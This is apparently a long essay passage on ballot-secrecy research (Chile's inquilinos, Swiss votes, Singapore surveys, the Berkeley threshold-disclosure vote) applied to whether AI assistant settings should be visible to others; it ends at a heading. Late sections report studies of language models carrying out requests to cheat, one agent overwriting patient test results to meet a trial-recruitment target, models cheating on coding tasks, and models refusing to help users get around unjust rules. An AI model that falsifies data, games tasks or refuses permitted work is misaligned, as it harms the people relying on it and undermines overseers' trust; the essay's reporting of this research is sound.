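Baland and Robinson tested their theory in Chile, where many farm workers were *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on the landlord's estate. Until 1958 each party issued its own ballot papers, and voters had to ask for the one they wanted. Only literate people could register, so landlords taught their workers to sign their names, and they went with them to the polls. Inquilinos who disobeyed risked losing their homes as well as their jobs. On 31 May 1958, a law introduced a single official ballot that listed every party.

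The researchers compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities. The vote share of the right-wing parties, which landowners traditionally backed, fell by 30.3 percentage points where inquilinos were more common than in the median municipality and by 16.2 points where they were less common. The difference of 14.1 points is a rough estimate of how much more the right lost where landlords had more workers to control. In the province of Colchagua, the right's share fell from 70.2% to 22.5%.

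The right was also losing support for other reasons, as its 16-point fall elsewhere shows. The centrist Christian Democrats were growing, and another 1958 law banned electoral pacts between parties. But these changes do not easily explain why the right lost so much more where inquilinos were common. In 1957, the right's vote share was about 6 points higher in municipalities where the ratio of inquilinos to voters was 14 percentage points higher. By 1965 this difference had "completely disappeared", according to *Land and Power* (2008), the published version of Baland and Robinson's study.

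The estimates are uncertain. Nobody had recorded how many voters were inquilinos, so Baland and Robinson had to make assumptions about who had registered. The electorate also grew between the two elections, and the results weakened when they allowed each province to follow its own trend.

Land prices provide a separate check. If landlords could trade their workers' votes for money or favours, anyone who bought an estate also bought influence over those votes, so a secret ballot should have lowered the price of land. Baland and Robinson (2012) found in *The Political Value of Land* that the reform lowered land prices by about 26% in the areas where ties between landlords and inquilinos were strongest.

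The 2011 draft of that study used 1,117 newspaper advertisements for farms, so it measured asking prices rather than sale prices. Landowners may also have feared that a left-wing government would take their land. Baland and Robinson think this unlikely, because a conservative won the presidency in 1958, share prices rose afterwards, and Chile did not allow the state to take farms simply for being large until 1967.

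They also estimated what the votes were worth from the prices parties paid for votes in Chilean cities around 1915. Control over inquilinos' votes accounted for 3.7% to 13.2% of a large farm's value, or up to 26.4% if the landlord also controlled their spouses' votes. Control over the votes of everyone who worked on the farm would have been worth 10.1% to 41.0%. The fall of about 26% in land prices therefore fits these vote prices only if landlords controlled more than the inquilinos' own votes. If they controlled only those votes, they may have gained more from political influence than vote prices reflect, or something else may also have pushed land prices down.

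### Four Swiss votes on one question

Switzerland introduced the secret ballot in 1872. In two votes in 1866, one in 1875 and one in 1877, Swiss men refused to extend the vote to most of the roughly 20% of male citizens who lacked it. Many of those without the vote were poor people who had moved between cantons.

In *Landholding Inequality, Social Control, and Mass Opposition to Suffrage Extension*, Emmenegger, Thoma and Walter (2023) found that support for extending the vote was lower where a few people owned much of the land, although most voters there were not large landowners. Landowners employed these voters, leased them fields and lent them money. But they also influenced schools and churches, so some voters may have come to share the landowners' views.

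Emmenegger and Thoma, in *The Secret Ballot, Landholding Inequality, and Popular Support for Suffrage Extension*, used the change in 1872 to distinguish between these explanations. They found that the secret ballot significantly weakened the link between unequal landholding and opposition to reform. Secrecy wouldn't change the votes of people who sincerely opposed reform, so some people had probably been voting under pressure. The abstract, from a 2025 conference, gives the direction of this effect but not its size. The study covers only two votes before the change and two after, so it is weaker evidence than Chile's, but it supports the same conclusion.

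### People who doubt that their vote is secret

Some people may doubt that their choices are secret even when the law makes those choices impossible to discover. In a nationally representative US survey, Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2012), in *Is There a Secret Ballot?*, found that 25% of people did not believe their ballot choices were kept secret. Social influences appeared to have more effect on how these people voted.

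Gerber, Huber and colleagues tested whether reassuring people about ballot secrecy would raise turnout in *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* (2011). Before the 2010 election, registered voters received letters explaining how the law protects the secrecy of the ballot. The letters raised turnout among people with no record of voting but made no apparent difference to those who had voted before. Their follow-up study, *Nongovernmental Campaign Communication Providing Ballot Secrecy Assurances Increases Turnout* (2017), found a gain of about 3.8 percentage points among recently registered people who had never voted, compared with a group that received official election mail that did not mention secrecy.

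The 2014 follow-up found a smaller effect. A non-profit group sent similar letters in six states, and turnout among 281,929 people, nearly all under 55, rose from 13% to 14%. Mail that barely mentioned secrecy raised turnout by 0.8 points, which was not clearly different from the effect of the secrecy letters. A separate test on people aged 55 and over found no effect. Official letters may be more convincing than a non-profit's, or the 2014 letters may have raised turnout mainly by reminding people to vote. Neither experiment shows that people had faced threats, but the 2010 result suggests that doubt about secrecy can keep some people from voting. Users who doubt that their settings are private might likewise leave them blank.

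In Singapore, some voters have changed their votes without receiving any threat. Each ballot has a serial number, as in Britain, so officials could in theory trace it. There is no evidence that they ever have. Ostwald and Riambau (2021), in *Voting Behavior under Doubts of Ballot Secrecy*, surveyed 1,002 Singaporeans shortly after the 2020 election:

| What respondents said | Share |
| --- | --- |
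| The government keeps track of how individuals vote | 27.9% |
| People who vote for the opposition may face personal penalties | 11.2% |
| They had voted for the ruling party against their own preference, for fear of such penalties | 5.1% |

When the researchers asked some respondents only about "a recent election", 3% of them said they had voted against their preference. Many people who doubted the secrecy of the ballot expected no penalty. This fits the condition that discovery matters only if it leads to a loss.

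Those who did expect penalties most often mentioned jobs and access to government services. More than 80% of Singaporeans live in public housing, and the state also runs most schools and the pension fund. Even a small chance of losing something this valuable can be enough to change a vote. If a voter sees a 2% chance of a loss worth 1,000, the expected loss is 20, which outweighs a value of 10 from voting freely. Ostwald and Riambau also point out that the opposition has little prospect of taking power, so a vote for it may seem to achieve little.

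These votes can still affect results. Ostwald and Riambau estimate that if 3% of voters in 2020 had been voting out of fear, the ruling party would have lost five more seats without their votes. If 5% had, it would have lost twelve more. The party won 83 of the 93 seats.

Promises of privacy may not reassure such people, particularly if the authorities later change the rules. During the pandemic, Singapore's authorities said nobody would access contact-tracing data unless a user tested positive. Months later, a minister told parliament that police could use the data in criminal investigations. Users would have similar reasons to doubt a provider that promised to keep settings private and then opened them to investigators.

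### How an offer can create doubt

People may also take an attempt to influence them as a sign that someone can check what they do. Ascencio and Chang (2025), in *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy?*, asked 1,043 Mexicans to imagine an election in which a broker worked for the candidate they opposed. Half read that the broker had offered them goods, and the others read that the broker had not. The offer raised from 33% to 40% the share who thought the broker could probably find out how they voted.

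Ascencio and Chang then had 70 students in Abu Dhabi play an election game for money. Candidates had a 40% chance of being able to check votes and fine people who took a payment without voting for them. When a candidate offered money, 83% of participants guessed that the candidate could check votes, compared with 10% when the candidate made no offer. Receiving an offer raised the estimated probability of voting for that candidate from 6% to 63%.

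Gratitude or a sense of obligation could explain part of this. Offers raised support by 51 percentage points even among participants who didn't see an offer as evidence that the candidate could check, and by 78 points among those who saw it as certain proof. The 27-point difference suggests that the change in beliefs mattered too. Participants who took an offer as evidence were being reasonable, because candidates who could check made offers much more often than those who couldn't. In the real world, however, a candidate might bluff about being able to check.

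The café manager might do the same by falsely claiming that the company can read its employees' settings. If this raised the waiter's estimate of the chance of being found out from 10% to 30%, the expected loss would rise from 10 to 30, and the waiter would delete the instruction. To prevent this pressure, users must know what others can see and be able to confirm it.

### Bosses, partners, parents, landlords and officials

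An employer's power over an employee depends on how much worse off the employee would be in the next best job. A programmer with three other offers can refuse to show a manager her assistant's settings, but a farm worker whose visa and housing both come with the job is in much the same position as an inquilino, a Chilean tenant labourer. Employers could also use that power on somebody else's behalf. In Baland and Robinson's model, the right-wing party can buy votes more cheaply from landlords than from independent voters. A political campaign that wanted thousands of assistants to favour its news sources might find it cheaper to approach a few large employers than to persuade each user.

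A partner may control the home or the household's money, and can often see the settings easily by picking up the user's phone. A student whose parents pay for university might delete the instruction "Help me find a church nearby" before going home for the summer, in case they see it. Parents of young children have good reasons to check the instructions given to an assistant, and most such checks are not coercion. But the student is an adult, and a threat to stop paying the fees over that instruction would be coercion.

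Landlords have the most power before a tenant signs a lease, especially where housing is scarce. Officials can have power over people they have never met. If a welfare office could read applicants' settings, some applicants would probably remove criticism of the government even if nobody asked them to, as some voters in Singapore changed their votes.

It may take a larger threat to make a user give up an instruction than to make a voter give up a vote, since an instruction usually takes effect and a single vote rarely decides anything. A user can also change a setting just before an inspection and change it back afterwards. But settings stay in place between inspections, so a manager who keeps checking has more than one chance to find them. Suppose the manager checks a random tenth of the staff each month, and keeping the union instruction is worth 20 to the waiter in total. The chance of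 discovery is 19% over two months, 27% over three and 72% over a year. If the waiter would lose 100 on being discovered, they might risk two months but not three.

It is unclear how often people demand to see someone's AI settings or chats. Song and colleagues' study of shared chatbot accounts, described earlier, offers some of the closest evidence, but its interviewees read one another's chats because they had access through the shared account. The study shows that people have the opportunity to look, but not that anyone used threats. Demands could also go unreported, because people who are afraid of a boss or partner have good reason to keep quiet.

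### When showing is voluntary but silence is suspicious

A landlord may not need to demand applicants' AI settings in order to see them. Suppose five people apply for flats, and the landlord would score them at 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 after reading their settings. Applicants can choose whether to show their settings, and the landlord gives everyone who doesn't the average score of that group.

1. If nobody shows anything, everyone gets 60. The tenants who would score 100 and 80 do better by showing their settings.
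2. The average for the other three is now 40, so the tenant who would score 60 shows them too.
3. The average falls to 30, so the tenant who would score 40 does the same.
4. The last tenant can stay silent, but the landlord now knows that this tenant would score 20.

If tenants can show landlords their AI assistants' settings, those with the most attractive settings will volunteer them, and landlords may come to suspect anyone who doesn't. Staying silent then protects nobody, even though each tenant chose freely whether to disclose. Economists call this process unravelling. A law that only forbade landlords to ask would not prevent it, because some tenants would still volunteer their settings.

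The process can stop early if tenants have other reasons to keep their settings private. Suppose each tenant would give up 25 points to avoid exposing the health details and family matters in the rest of the file. The tenant who would score 100 still shows it, because 75 is better than the silent average of 60. That average falls to 50, and the tenant who would score 80 shows the file too, because 55 is better than 50. The average then falls to 40. The tenant who would score 60 would end up with 35 by showing the file, so that tenant and the remaining two stay silent, and the landlord cannot tell them apart.

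A tool that revealed only the approved lines could reduce the cost from 25 to 5, and then all but the last tenant would show their settings. Making disclosure less intrusive can therefore put more pressure on those who would prefer not to disclose. Stronger proof would also add pressure, because a landlord has less reason to reward settings that a tenant could have faked. The secret ballot prevents unravelling because voters cannot prove how they voted.

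The tenant who would score 20 could also rewrite the settings. If the landlord dislikes an instruction to report repairs to the council, the tenant might delete it and lose the help it provided. Whether this is coercion depends on whether tenants can rent elsewhere. They can if only one landlord prefers compliant tenants, but if every landlord in town does, the landlords are withholding homes that tenants depend on, and tenants have to change their settings to get one.

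### Where dependence is weak

The Chilean evidence also suggests that visibility exposes people to little coercion when they have less to lose. Before 1958, Chile's other farm workers voted under the same rules as inquilinos, but municipalities with more of them did not show the same extra support for the right. Baland and Robinson suggest that city employers also found votes harder to control, because they paid less of a premium over what workers could earn elsewhere, could not monitor workers' politics as easily and had employees with better alternatives.

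Open voting has also survived in Switzerland, where people in most municipalities and two cantons vote by attending a public assembly (Schaub and Rochat, 2025, *Assembly Democracy between Social Selectivity and Equality*). Mueller, Gerber and Schaub (2021) question the common view that only secret voting is free. In the kind of assembly they describe, citizens raise their hands or divide into opposing groups, and officials often estimate the majority without counting. The survival of these assemblies is evidence against the idea that open voting always leads to widespread coercion, though it doesn't rule out that some people feel pressure there.

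Many Americans also choose to tell other people how they voted. More than 70% said they did in the survey that Gerber and colleagues published in 2012. But they could choose whom to tell and could lie, which a user whose settings were open to everyone could not do.

Most users would probably face little coercion if a stranger could read their settings. But if anyone could read them, so could the user's boss, landlord and partner. Even if only 3% of users changed a setting out of fear, about the share of people in Singapore who admitted changing a recent vote for that reason, they would probably be the people with the most to lose by refusing. One example is a farm worker whose visa, job and home all depend on the same employer.

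## Whether being seen makes people conform or act for the common good

Few users depend on anyone as completely as that farm worker does. But people also change their choices when onlookers can do nothing worse than disapprove. Mill, Brennan and Pettit thought the prospect of disapproval would make voters more public-spirited, while defenders of privacy think it makes people conform. Two experiments have tested how people vote when others can see their votes but cannot threaten them, and the results seem at first to support opposite sides.

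### A vote at Berkeley

In *Threshold Disclosure in Collective Decisions*, Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026) had 298 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, vote on whether the university should allow transgender women to compete in women's college sports. The students voted online in October and November 2025, knowing that the totals would go to the Chancellor's office and might influence policy. The researchers chose this question partly because earlier work at Berkeley had found that students' public statements on it differed from their private beliefs. About 80% of participants said supporting the proposal was the more acceptable position to express on campus.

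The researchers split the students at random into three groups. After the vote, each student received a list of everyone in their own group. The private group's list gave only names. The public group's list also showed how each person had voted, with a blank beside those who had abstained. In the third group, a threshold rule let students choose when the list would show their vote.

| | Private | Public | Threshold |
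| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstained | 21.7% | 37.1% | 17.2% |
| Voted against the proposal | 43.4% | 22.9% | 42.5% |
| Voted for the proposal | 34.9% | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| Support among those who voted | 44.6% | 63.6% | 48.6% |

The proposal lost in the private group and won in the public one. Votes against it were 20.5 percentage points lower in the public group, but votes for it were only about 5 points higher. Abstentions account for the other 15 points, so it seems that voting in public led more opponents to abstain than to switch sides.

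The economist Timur Kuran calls this behaviour preference falsification: expressing a preference that differs from one's real one because of what other people will think. It can reinforce itself. In the model Braghieri and colleagues use, the stigma of supporting an unpopular option doubles if its share of the vote halves. Opponents made up 55% of voters in the private group and 36% in the public one. By that formula, each opponent in the public group faced about one and a half times as much stigma as they would have if 55% had voted that way. The experiment did not measure stigma directly, so this is only an illustration.

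The campus laboratory could not recruit the roughly 1,200 participants the researchers had planned for. They also tested only one question on one campus, where students who called themselves liberal outnumbered conservatives by ten to one. The private group voted 46 to 37 against the proposal, a margin so close that Berkeley's students as a whole might privately support it. The finding that votes against the proposal fell is much more secure, since a gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

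### An election with money at stake

At Berkeley, nobody could say which result was better for the people affected. Morton and Ou, in *Public Voting and Prosocial Behavior*, removed that difficulty by paying people according to who won. Ten students at a large American university voted in each election. Six of them earned more if party A won, and the other four earned more if party B won. In two kinds of election, B was better for the group as a whole:

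| Result | Each of the six gets | Each of the four gets | Total for all ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wins, in either kind of election | $25 | $5 | $170 |
| B wins, equal payments | $20 | $20 | $200 |
| B wins, unequal payments | $18 | $23 | $200 |

When one of the six voted for B, the vote was prosocial, meaning that the voter gave up some of their own money to benefit the group. Voting cost $2 and abstaining was free. One randomly drawn ballot decided each election, so every vote had a real chance of deciding it. In the secret elections, not even the experimenters could tell who had voted for whom. In the public ones, all ten voters chose at the same time and then showed their choices to the room. The voters were strangers who knew each other only by number and were not allowed to talk, so nobody could bribe or threaten anyone.

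With unequal payments, the six chose B, the better option for the group, 12% of the time when voting was secret and 38% when it was public. A's chance of winning fell from 53% under secret voting to 26% under public voting.

Some of the public benefit came from people turning out to vote for their own interests. Abstention among the four, who earned more if B won, fell from 42% to 3%. Based on the average voting rates, this higher turnout alone would have lowered A's chance of winning by about 10 points, compared with about 20 points for the change among the six alone.

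With equal payments, the six chose B 6% of the time whether they voted in public or in secret. This is odd, because voting for B cost them less in those elections and the outcome was fairer. The equal elections always came first in these sessions, so people may have needed time to learn. Morton and Ou also ran sessions in which 60 people voted both ways with equal payments, and the six chose B 8% of the time in public and 4% in secret. In further sessions, where people's roles changed between rounds, voters who stood to lose from the prosocial option chose it 15% of the time in public and 4% in secret. Publicity therefore seems to make people somewhat less selfish, but how much less is uncertain. The 27-point advantage comes from comparing only 20 public voters with 40 secret ones.

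Another 20 people voted in a setup where the experimenters could see each person's choice but the other voters couldn't. With unequal payments, the six then chose B only 1% of the time. They seem to have cared what their fellow voters thought but not what a neutral official thought. If users feel the same about their AI settings, an auditor would change their choices very little. That would suit people who want audits to leave lawful choices alone, but it would also mean that an auditor cannot replace the public Mill wanted voters to answer to.

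Morton and Ou also let the 60 people who had tried both methods choose one for later elections. A third of those who stood to lose money if B won still preferred public voting. Some probably chose the method under which they had won more often, but this doesn't explain all of these choices. Others in the same position preferred secrecy because it let them express their true feelings without pressure.

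### Why both results can be true

In both experiments, being seen moved people towards what they thought the audience approved of. In the laboratory, the audience included four people who would each lose $15 or $18 if A won, so the vote the audience approved of was usually also the one that helped the people affected. At Berkeley, the audience was a list of fellow students, most of whom probably had no personal stake in women's college sports. Their approval depended more on campus politics.

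The Berkeley experiment shows that the public vote was a worse guide to what students privately thought about transgender athletes. It can't show whether the public or the private majority was right, but the finding matters even to people who agree with the public result, because a university that relied on that result would misjudge how much support its policy had.

Audiences can also push people in laboratory experiments towards worse choices. In the sessions where roles changed, some voters were outnumbered but stood to gain from the option that was better for the group. None voted against that option in secret, but about 9% did in public, which cost them money and made the group poorer. Morton and Ou did not find this in their main sessions, so the evidence is weak, but we would expect it if people sometimes simply follow the majority.

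The results on abstention also seem to conflict, since it rose with publicity at Berkeley and fell in the laboratory. Abstaining may have looked different to others in the two settings. A blank beside a Berkeley student's name could mean that the student was busy or undecided. In the laboratory, people who would gain from B's victory but abstained were visibly saving $2 while others paid to vote. The six had more reason to abstain in public. In one pair of sessions, which had 16 equal-payment rounds instead of eight, they abstained 75% of the time in public and 56% in secret over the last eight rounds, which suggests that they may have learned to avoid being seen voting for themselves.

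Whether visible AI settings would do good therefore depends on who reads them and what those readers approve of. Applicants who read a landlord's ranking rules will mostly approve of fair ones, but colleagues who read how a user's assistant summarises the news may approve only of summaries that match their own politics. Brennan and Pettit expected people with varied friends to look for reasons that everyone could accept, but they admitted that this might fail in like-minded communities. The Berkeley result comes from a campus with ten liberals for every conservative, which is close to such a community, so it weakens their argument less than it first appears to.

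### Good conduct that others can see

Publicity can make people behave better in public but worse out of sight. Moral licensing is the tendency to behave worse in one matter after behaving well in another. *Moral Licensing* (Hong, Tirole and Zhang, 2026) explains this tendency by arguing that after a good deed everyone sees, bad behavior in front of a few people does less harm to a person's reputation.

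Suppose people's generosity is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Everyone above 20 gives to charity when the whole town can see, but only those above 70 also give when just a neighbour can see. Consider what the neighbour infers about someone's generosity:

1. If the person gives in front of the neighbour, their generosity is between 70 and 100, so the neighbour's best guess is 85.
2. If the person refuses and the neighbour knows nothing else, the best guess is 35, halfway between 0 and 70. Refusing has cost the person 50 points of reputation.
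3. If the person refuses but the neighbour has seen them give in public, the best guess is 45, halfway between 20 and 70. Refusing now costs only 40 points.

Giving in public has made it easier for people to be stingy in private. Hong and colleagues tested this with 179 students at Wuhan University in China, who could pay for lunches for up to five low-paid street cleaners. Each lunch cost the student 20 yuan and gave the cleaner 30. Five observers rated each student's generosity, and students earned more money for higher ratings.

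The researchers varied how many of the five cleaners were in a public group. All five observers could see how the student treated this group, but only some could see how the student treated the rest. For example, with one cleaner in the public group, helping that cleaner cost 20 yuan and all five observers saw it, while helping the other four cost 80 yuan and only four observers saw it. With four cleaners in the public group, helping them cost 80 yuan, and only one observer saw how the student treated the fifth.

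When all the observers saw everything, just under 60% of students gave. With one cleaner in the public group, the odds that a student would help that cleaner were about three times as high, but the odds of helping the other four were 45% lower. With four cleaners in the public group, students were no longer clearly more likely to help those four, and the odds of helping the fifth were 79% lower. Total giving did not rise steadily as more of it became public. When ratings were worth more money, students gave less in total with two cleaners in the public group than when all the observers saw everything.

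This test of the theory is careful but artificial. The researchers paid students for their reputations, and some people could still see the "private" choices, though fewer than saw the public ones. A quarter of the students also behaved in ways the theory doesn't predict. Still, any rule that makes AI settings visible is likely to leave chats less visible than the settings. A landlord could publish the instruction "Treat every applicant with respect" and then tell the assistant in a chat to reject anyone who asks about repairs. People who had read the published instruction might even give the landlord the benefit of the doubt.

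In the model, this gap between public and private conduct closes if observers dislike hypocrisy enough. But they can punish it only if they find out about it, so someone would need to compare the landlord's published settings with what the assistant did, at least occasionally.

### Showing a choice only when others share it

The third group at Berkeley used a method called threshold disclosure, which shows a person's vote only if enough others voted the same way. It worked like this:

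1. Each student voted for or against the proposal, or abstained.
2. Those who voted chose a threshold, the smallest share of voters who had to agree with them before the list could show their vote. A threshold of 0% meant always showing it, and 100% meant never showing it.
3. The organisers counted the votes.
4. They sent out a list of everyone's names, with votes beside the names of those whose thresholds the result had met. Everyone else had a blank, and the list did not reveal anyone's threshold.

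In this group, 51.4% of voters opposed the proposal and 48.6% supported it. The median threshold was 75% among opponents and 45% among supporters. The list therefore included a supporter with the median threshold for that side, but not an opponent with theirs. It showed the votes of 29 people, a third of the group, with 18 for the proposal and 11 against.

In this group, 42.5% of students opposed the proposal, close to the 43.4% in the private group. But with so few students, the true difference could be nearly 15 points in either direction. The named votes were also a misleading sample, since most of them supported a proposal that most voters opposed. Anyone using this method should also publish the totals, as Braghieri and colleagues did.

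The method works only if a blank does not reveal how someone voted. Of the 58 students with blanks, 26 had voted against, 17 had voted for and 15 had abstained. A reader who knew these numbers would estimate a 45% chance that a student with a blank had voted against, barely above the 43% for the whole group. Without the 15 abstainers, the chance would have been 60%. If every supporter had also agreed to appear, every blank would have meant a vote against.

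People with unpopular views can therefore hide among the abstainers. Where few people abstain, Braghieri and colleagues suggest choosing some voters at random and keeping their votes anonymous, whether or not those voters want anonymity. This won't help if the stigma is so strong that people change their votes to avoid the slightest suspicion.

An AI provider could offer something similar. Suppose a company's employees can tell their assistants to lead news summaries with left-wing sources, right-wing sources or neither. One employee chooses right-wing sources and a threshold of 40%. At the end of the month, colleagues see this choice beside the employee's name only if at least 40% of those who picked a side chose right-wing sources. People who never opened the settings page would count as abstainers. There would probably be many of them, so colleagues could infer very little from a blank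 beside someone's name.

This method would be harder to apply to AI settings than to a vote. Employees can change their settings at any time, so the right-wing share might fall to 15% the month after the names appear, when colleagues have already read them. Someone who wanted to expose people could open fake accounts to push the share over 40%. A manager could order everyone to choose a threshold of 0% and then check the list, so the method does not protect people from the threats discussed in the previous section. It also needs a menu of fixed choices, because no two people write the same paragraph of instructions. The provider might not have to know who chose what, since Braghieri and colleagues point out that encrypted votes could enforce the rule automatically.

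More importantly, threshold disclosure does not hold people to account for choices they want to hide. A landlord who tells an assistant to mark down applicants from one part of town will set the threshold at 100%. If the method does restore private behaviour, it also restores any selfishness that publicity would have discouraged. Threshold disclosure is better for finding out whether others share one's views than for checking how people use their power.

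It might be more useful to the applicants. Braghieri and colleagues suggest thresholds for reports of harassment or discrimination, so that nobody has to be the first to complain. Rejected applicants who suspected a landlord's assistant of discrimination could each file a complaint that stayed sealed until, say, nine others had complained about the same landlord.

### Political slant, honesty and religion

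None of these experiments involved AI settings, so any predictions about settings have to be carried over from votes and donations.

If a user's neighbours or colleagues can see which political sources the user's assistant prefers, users with locally unpopular preferences will probably delete them. They will be less likely to replace them with the opposite preferences, since most of the change at Berkeley was towards silence. Visible settings should therefore look more left-wing than private ones on a liberal campus and more right-wing in a conservative town, and more of them should be blank in both places. If users in both places moved towards balanced sources instead, that would support Brennan and Pettit.

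The effect will probably be smaller than at Berkeley, because a user who deletes the instruction gets a less useful news summary every morning. But users could delete it and ask for their preferred sources in chat, which would leave their summaries unchanged. Either way, making the summary's slant visible would produce conformity without any apparent public benefit, because a summary that only the user reads affects hardly anyone else.

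The case for visibility is strongest for settings about honesty towards counterparties. Almost everyone approves of an instruction such as "Don't invent rival offers", and the people a lie would hurt most approve most strongly. If landlords could read that part of a tenant's settings, more tenants would probably choose honesty, even if it meant a slightly worse deal. The size of the increase depends on how many tenants would let an assistant lie for them if the setting were private.

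The audience also matters. Users might choose less honest settings if the only people who see them are other salespeople in a team that admires hard bargaining. Researchers could test this by showing the same kind of settings to customers in one group and to colleagues in another. They should judge the result by what the assistants tell customers, because moral licensing could lead users to display an honest setting and then tell the assistant in chat to lie.

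Disclosure could push people to appear more religious or less, depending on who can see their settings. A student whose devout parents can read the settings may tell an assistant to order only halal food and keep Friday lunchtimes free for prayers, without wanting either. The same student may delete both instructions before starting a job at a firm where nobody else is religious. If both the parents and the firm can read the settings, the student's safest choice is to leave the settings blank and make these arrangements without the assistant.

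Feigning piety is more of a burden in an assistant's settings than in conversation, because the assistant will act on it. The student will keep getting halal groceries unless they override the instruction each time. Researchers can use these overrides to detect preference falsification without asking people about their faith. If users with visible settings override their religious instructions far more often than users with private ones, some of the visible instructions are probably insincere.

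Threshold disclosure could help religious minorities find each other if the threshold is a number of people rather than a percentage. In a firm of 300 people with 12 Muslims, even a 5% threshold would keep all 12 hidden. With a threshold of ten, they could appear together, and none of them would have to go first. *Threshold Voting Mechanism* (Braghieri and Bursztyn, 2025), the registration of the Berkeley experiment, describes the threshold as a number of people.

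## What people choose when they set a machine's values

Votes and donations are only indirect evidence about AI settings. In a smaller group of experiments, people set a machine's values themselves. In some of these, people asked the machine to behave worse than they would have in person, and in others they asked it to behave better.

### A dial between accuracy and profit

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used a standard test of honesty. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

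Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it. The first study assigned 597 Americans to one of four methods. In the second, with 801 people, those in the three program groups could choose to report in person instead, and about half did. The results hardly differed between people who had to use the program and people who chose to:

| Method | What the participant did | Fully honest |
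| --- | --- | --- |
| In person | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Stated what the program should report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| Training data | Picked a set of past reports for the program to learn from: honest, partly dishonest or all sixes | About 50% |
| Dial | Picked one of seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. A rule such as "if I roll a 2, report a 6" makes the lie obvious, but the dial lets people ask for more money and leave the lying to the program. Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, compares this to telling someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Tempted to cheat?*).

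The 15% figure slightly exaggerates how dishonest people were with the dial, because only one of its seven positions counted as honest and a setting even one notch away counted as partial cheating. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead, and when they changed the dial's labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit".

Most assistants take written instructions, and these produced much less cheating than the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, they judged that about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, while independent raters put the share at 40%. In a similar game about tax, where under-reporting income took money from the Red Cross, about 22% of instructions asked for cheating. In the die-roll game, people's instructions were about as honest for a machine as for a human agent, and in the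 tax game the difference was small.

### Knowing what the dial does

In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues found that people were no more honest when they could preview what the program would report at each position of the dial. They gave the preview to half of 788 people to test whether people turn the dial up because they are unsure what it will do. Those with the preview used it, looking at 7.5 positions on average, while the others looked at 2.8. On a scale where 1 is fully accurate and 7 means all sixes, people with the preview chose 4.28 on average, and those without it chose 4.09.

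Changing the labels led people to choose more honest settings. For half the participants, the dial ran from "maximize honesty" to "maximize cheating", although each position did the same thing as before. The average fell from 4.80 to 3.56. The share choosing full honesty rose from 11% to 30%, and the share choosing all sixes fell from 31% to 20%.

This suggests that many people will knowingly cheat as long as the label doesn't call it cheating. A more innocent possibility is that some participants thought researchers who offered a "profit" setting were happy for them to use it, an impression the new label would have corrected.

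The preview showed users what their own settings did. Neither it nor the studies by Köbis and colleagues revealed users' settings to anyone except the researchers. Because the researchers knew every setting and the true rolls, these studies did not test strict privacy either.

### Whether the machine goes along

In the dial experiments, the program always followed its instructions. Köbis and colleagues also gave people's written requests to human agents and to language models. The humans carried out about 40% of the requests for full cheating on the die rolls, even though complying earned them more. Of the language models, which are now several generations old, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98%, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79%.

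Newer models differ widely in how often they deliberately break rules to meet a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models simulated jobs with targets that were hard to reach honestly. One job was to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. Another 25 had test results just over the limit. The model Minimax-M2.7 decided that these 25 results were probably data entry errors and overwrote them, although nobody had suggested this. Across 40 such scenarios, deliberate violations ranged from none for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% of runs for Grok 4.20.

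Models released months apart by the same company can also differ. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 versions on coding tasks where they could cheat, with 60 attempts each. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, cheated 96.7% of the time, while GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September, never did. The June version of Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5, a month newer, in 1.7%. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports the opposite fault in some language models, which refuse to help users get around rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd.

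None of these later tests repeats the die-roll requests, so they don't show how often current models would obey a plain instruction to cheat. But they suggest that the instruction "maximize profit" could be harmless in one model and lead to fraud in another.

### Programming a car to be considerate

In 2019, Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch published experiments in which programming a machine in advance made people more cooperative. The experiments had 1,225 participants in total, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Gratch had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that people become more selfish when they act through human representatives.

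Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans each played a prisoner's dilemma with three other people. Their simulated car stopped ten times, and each time they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off for the sake of the environment. Half decided on the spot, and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed it were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off.

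Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that the effect persisted when people could reprogram their cars during the game, and that it also appeared in an abstract version without cars. The researchers attribute this to immediate rewards being less tempting to people who decide in advance.

An earlier study by the same team suggests that the machine may not matter much. In *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People’s Interests Are Represented*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) had people divide money with someone else, directly or through an agent. People offered more through an agent and were more likely to reject unfair offers. But people who decided their answers in advance without an agent rejected unfair offers too. People instructing an agent have to think through all the situations that might arise and find one rule for all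 of them, which may lead them to consider the other side's position.

Letting a machine take over a decision is different from setting its values. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado et al. (2023) had people drive small robotic cars over the internet and found that automatic safety systems could weaken the usual give-and-take between drivers.

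### Why the results point in different directions

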